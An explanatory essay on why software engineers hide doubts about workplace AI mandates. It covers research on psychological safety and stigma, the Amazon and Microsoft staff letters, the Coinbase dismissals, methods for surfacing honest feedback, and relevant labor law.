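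Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their errors. In an earlier study of eight hospital units, she had expected better-run teams to have fewer medication errors, but they had more on record. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to report errors. Similarly, a company that hears no complaints about an AI tool may have an excellent tool or staff who are afraid to complain.

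People also bring beliefs about speaking up from earlier jobs. In 2011, James Detert and Edmondson identified five such beliefs through interviews at a technology company and then surveys. Employees believed that they should not criticize something the boss helped to create, speak without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in public. They also believed that speaking up harms careers. These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for differences between people and workplaces, so a friendly manager may not be enough to get people talking.

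Most of these beliefs apply to an AI mandate. The chief executive has often announced it in public, and an engineer's manager has to enforce it. Solid data is also hard to get. Developers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

### The mum effect

The mum effect is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970 following an experiment. Participants learned that a stranger about to arrive had received a phone call with good or bad news. They usually told the stranger the good news, but when the news was bad, they were much more likely to mention only that there had been a call.

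In a 2003 study, Bernard Tan, Jeff Smith and colleagues ran matching laboratory experiments in two countries. Participants were more willing to report bad news about a software project when the organization encouraged reporting, and when their superiors could find out anyway. In 2007 Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace estimated from a survey of 56 software project managers that about 60% of status reports were biased. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

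Executives can easily see from a usage dashboard who is not using AI, but not whether it helps those who are. If the experiments are a guide, staff will be most tempted to hide whether it helps them.

Bad news can also fail to reach senior executives. Suppose an engineer's warning has to pass through four managers, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on. The warning then has only a 24% chance of reaching the chief executive, who may still discount it, a tendency known as the deaf effect.

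### What a usage target makes unsafe to say

An engineer who says that an assistant did not help with the payment system is giving information about the assistant, but when there is a usage target, the remark can sound like an excuse for low use. The engineer alone risks a worse review, while the company benefits from the information, so it is safer for the engineer to send a few pointless queries and say nothing.

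Silence can also make the remaining complaints less reliable. Suppose an AI assistant is useless for the work of 20 engineers out of 100, and another ten have never properly tried it. If all 30 say it doesn't help, two-thirds of the complaints are well founded. The company then sets a usage target, and 15 of the 20 pad their usage and keep quiet. The other ten still complain because they don't intend to comply. Only five of the 15 remaining complaints are well founded, so managers have more reason to see complaints as resistance, and speaking up becomes even riskier.

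Heavy users of an AI tool can criticize it most safely, because nobody can accuse them of avoiding it. But the tool also tends to suit their work best. A company that listens mainly to them will learn how to improve the tool for tasks where it already works, but little about the tasks where it fails.

An outcome target should cause less of this problem, since an engineer who meets it without AI has little to fear from saying so. A company can also promise, as Amazon did, to treat a bad result as "a finding, not a failing", but engineers will believe the promise only if low AI use doesn't count against them elsewhere.

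This argument is a prediction, because no published experiment has compared what engineers report with and without a usage target. A company could test it by setting a target for randomly chosen teams and asking engineers in every team whether the tool helps, with half of each team answering anonymously and half by name. If the target silences people, the gap between anonymous and named answers should be wider in the teams with a target.

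### Evidence from software companies

Staff can hide their doubts about AI even where nobody has to use it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) studied a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, a year after it began promoting AI. The company did not require staff to use AI, but they assessed themselves on five "maturity levels", and some felt pushed toward the upper ones. A test manager said everybody was "motivated to use AI by fear".

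The researchers interviewed 21 employees and found five psychological burdens: anxiety about answering for AI's output, a threatened sense of craft, less meaningful work, greater mental effort and distress about an uncertain future. All ten software engineers described the anxiety, the threat to their craft and the loss of meaning. Two of the five senior managers described the anxiety, and none described the threat to their craft or the loss of meaning. Managers who judge the rollout by their own experience could therefore miss much of the strain on their engineers.

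Employees kept quiet about both their use of AI and their doubts about it. Some did not share their experiments because they feared colleagues' judgment or weren't sure the rules allowed such experiments. When the researchers presented their findings, one engineer said colleagues had discussed some of the same points over lunch, but "we never openly confronted them".

The company did act on some criticism. It dropped GitHub Copilot after three months, when engineers reported poor code quality, and replaced it with Anthropic's tools. Engineers probably find it easier to say that one product writes bad code than to say that they fear for their jobs or dislike what their jobs have become.

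Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself, so distress is a poor sign of resistance. But the company's AI program director recruited the volunteers and knew who they were, which may have discouraged the harshest critics. The study also didn't compare the company with one that had no maturity levels, so it can't show how much the levels added to the fear.

*Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found similar pressures in a broader survey of 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Technostress is strain from using technology and adapting to it. Respondents described stress from learning new tools, staying accountable for technical work and preparing for an uncertain career. The researchers asked for experiences in which AI had made work harder, so the answers describe the stress but can't show how common it is. The researchers recruited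 most respondents through Prolific and call their findings preliminary.

### When using AI is the thing to hide

Experiments on stigma provide some of the best support for mandates. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University published four such experiments in 2025, with more than 4,400 participants in total. Participants expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and they were less willing to tell a manager they had used AI than to say they had used another kind of tool. Participants who read descriptions of employees did rate those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got similar help from elsewhere.

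Engineers also judge one another for using AI. Oguz Acar and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers at a technology company to evaluate the same piece of code, and told some of them that its author had used AI. Ratings of the code hardly differed, but engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower if they thought AI had helped. The drop was 13% when they thought the author was a woman and 6% when they thought it was a man. Engineers who did not use AI themselves judged the author most harshly.

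A mandate can remove this stigma because colleagues can't infer an engineer's skill from AI use when everyone has to use it. Suppose half of all engineers are highly skilled, and their colleagues believe that 40% of the highly skilled and 60% of the others use AI. When colleagues learn that an engineer uses AI, they lower their estimate of the chance that the engineer is highly skilled from 50% to 40%. Under a mandate, the estimate stays at 50%. Engineers who would benefit from AI no longer have to choose between using it and looking capable. This could matter most for women, who face the larger penalty.

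A strict mandate gives engineers a reason to hide when they don't use AI. An engineer who writes code by hand may look lazy or out of date, even when that is the best method for the task. Colleagues could still think less of someone who seems to rely on AI too much.

A company may be able to reduce the stigma without a quota. In the Duke experiments, the penalty disappeared when AI was clearly useful for the task, and managers who often used AI themselves did not prefer job candidates who avoided it. Senior engineers who are open about when they use AI and when they don't could therefore make both choices respectable. But most of these experiments used brief descriptions of imaginary people, and colleagues who have worked together for years know much more about each other.

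### The Amazon letter

In November 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group, published an open letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other senior leaders objecting to the company's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development". The signers wrote that Amazon was forcing them to use AI while planning to employ fewer people, and that they faced shorter deadlines and orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes.

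They demanded that Amazon power its data centers with new local renewable energy and stop making AI for oil and gas drilling. They also demanded that it not supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation, and that it set up working groups of non-managers with significant control over whether and how their parts of the company use AI, and over any AI-related layoffs. Jeff Watkins, technology chief at the consultancy CreateFuture, told LeadDev that employees were moving from raising general concerns to requesting formal structures, including the right to veto some uses of AI in their jobs.

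According to HR Grapevine's *'Staggering damage'* (2025), the group began collecting signatures in October, the month Amazon announced job cuts. The published letter lists 1,235 employees by job title, from principal engineers to warehouse staff and delivery drivers. The organizers collected contact details to check that signers worked at Amazon but promised to keep their names secret, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

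The signers made up about 0.08% of Amazon's 1.53 million employees. That figure is a poor measure of agreement because people who agree may be afraid to sign. The organizers acknowledged that fear: "We understand why you're scared because we are too."

In *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*, Paoli (2025) reports that Amazon denied abandoning its climate commitments, calling the claim "categorically false". When asked about jobs, a spokesperson pointed to an earlier memo on the layoffs that described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Neither reply addressed the complaint about wasteful AI tools.

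Amazon is not known to have created the working groups. It later let engineers use rival coding tools and invited them to document where AI doesn't help, but the letter asked for neither. Other complaints from engineers and the quality of the rival tools are at least as likely as the letter to explain those changes.

### The Microsoft letter

A year later, Microsoft workers objected more directly to their company's mandate. In an open letter that drew attention in November 2026, they criticized a "speed-at-all-costs" policy and wrote that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse" (Kerr, 2026, *Joyless and demoralizing*). They said they had to use AI in nearly every part of their jobs with little training, fix its poor output and remove features that didn't work well.

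Kanchwala, in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'*, lists the demands under three headings: no AI without worker input and protections, no AI without protections for communities, and no trading away of environmental promises for AI. The workers want a say in how Microsoft builds and uses AI, and an end to rewards or reprimands tied to AI use. Ending this practice would leave staff free to use the tools but remove the main reason to inflate their usage.

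The letter is signed "concerned Microsoft workers". Current and former employees circulated it, and contractors, interns and staff of subsidiaries such as GitHub could also sign. There appears to be no public count of signers or explanation of how the organizers verified them, so the letter is weaker evidence than Amazon's of how many people object. The signers' motives are also harder to judge because Microsoft had just offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 people, more than a quarter of its workforce.

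Microsoft does not appear to have answered the letter publicly or changed its policy on AI use. In early December, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that not every team had "got the memo" on AI (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template*). Some workers have turned to organizing. What We Will's *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call* invites staff to an online meeting on December 7 about layoffs, working conditions and AI accountability, though it does not mention the letter.

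### The Coinbase dismissals

Nobody at Coinbase published a letter or a list of demands. The public account of the dismissals comes from its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, who described them on a podcast. After colleagues predicted that it would take months to get half the engineers using AI, he gave engineers one week to set up the coding assistants, though they didn't have to use them every day. He invited anyone who missed the deadline to a Saturday meeting to explain why. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and he dismissed those who did not.

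Armstrong acknowledged that the approach was heavy-handed and that some staff disliked it, but thought it had made clear that AI was important. He did not say how many people he dismissed, and none is known to have given a public account. They may have objected to AI on principle, doubted that it would help or just ignored the message. Setting up a tool is a small request, so refusing it is weak evidence of a considered objection.

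The remaining engineers probably learned more from the dismissals than Armstrong intended. He asked for reasons, but in a meeting where people's jobs depended on the answer. An engineer who later found that an assistant was making a system less reliable could reasonably wonder whether that would count as a good reason not to use it. Coinbase has not reversed the policy.

### Telling objections apart

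Some objections contain information about the work, some defend jobs or a craft, and some are ethical refusals. Both letters include all three kinds. Microsoft's workers complained about having to fix bad output, about being replaced, and about contracts with US immigration authorities. A better coding assistant would resolve only the complaint about bad output.

Managers can reasonably reply that some resistance is just inertia. Few staff at the Chinese medical-device company tried its assistant before the company required them to, and people who have never used a tool can't know much about how well it works. People can also judge an algorithm's mistakes too harshly. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, participants who saw an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. A company that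 exempted everyone who objected would also struggle to change anything that depends on wide participation, such as shared tests for AI-written code.

A manager can learn more about why an engineer objects to AI by seeing what makes the objection go away than by asking, because an engineer who dislikes AI can always cite a technical problem.

| Reason for objecting | Example | What should reduce the objection | How a manager could check |
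|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the work | The assistant breaks rules in an old payment system | A better tool, or an exemption for that system | Ask a skilled AI user to try the same task |
| Defense of jobs or craft | Engineers fear replacement or miss writing code | Job guarantees, or time to work by hand | See whether the objection continues where AI clearly helps |
| Ethical refusal | An engineer objects to the energy AI uses | A change in the company's conduct | See whether the objection stays the same however good the tool is |
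| Inertia | An engineer has never opened the tool | Training and a few weeks' practice | See whether the objection fades after a fair trial |

An objection can be correct whatever the objector's motive. A tester who fears for her job may still be right that AI missed a serious fault. Engineers who defend their craft can also protect the company. Several engineers at the Danish company regularly wrote code without AI to keep their skills, and they need those skills to check what AI writes.

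When engineers say AI doesn't help much, managers can test the claim the way METR did, by tossing a coin to decide which tasks the engineers do with AI. If ten skeptical engineers each listed 20 upcoming tasks, only a large difference would show up clearly. But managers would still learn more from the test than from an argument, and the engineers would have helped design it.

Managers can also estimate how many people are keeping quiet without identifying any of them, using a version of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. They ask employees whether they have sent AI queries only to raise their usage. Each employee tosses a coin in private, then answers yes on heads and truthfully on tails, so a yes doesn't reveal whether that person has done it. If 600 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 500 of them did so because they got heads. The other 100 come from the roughly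 500 who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have padded their usage, give or take six percentage points.

### What the law protects

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A joint letter against tying AI use to performance reviews would probably qualify. An engineer who complains alone and only for personal reasons usually isn't protected. Supervisors usually aren't either, and they may include some of the software development managers who signed the Amazon letter. Protests about a company's customers or emissions are less likely to be protected unless employees connect them to their own working conditions. The law also generally doesn't protect employees who keep working but refuse part of the job, so a group that refused only to use AI could be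 fired.

In 2020, Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two leaders of the group behind the Amazon letter. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, found merit in their complaint. Amazon settled in 2021 and agreed to pay their lost wages.

German employees have more say over how a company monitors its staff. Where they have elected a works council to represent them, the employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce technology that can monitor behavior or performance. Courts apply this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone, so a dashboard of each engineer's token use would normally need agreement. The rule doesn't let a council block every use of AI. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court declined to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because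 the employer could not see what they did in them.

Whistleblower laws do not cover most of what a skeptical engineer would want to report. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the European Union's whistleblower directive covers breaches of EU law in particular fields. Wasting money on an AI tool, or merging code that nobody has read, is usually legal. A 2025 California law protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would not help an engineer at a retailer who warns that AI-written changes keep breaking the checkout.
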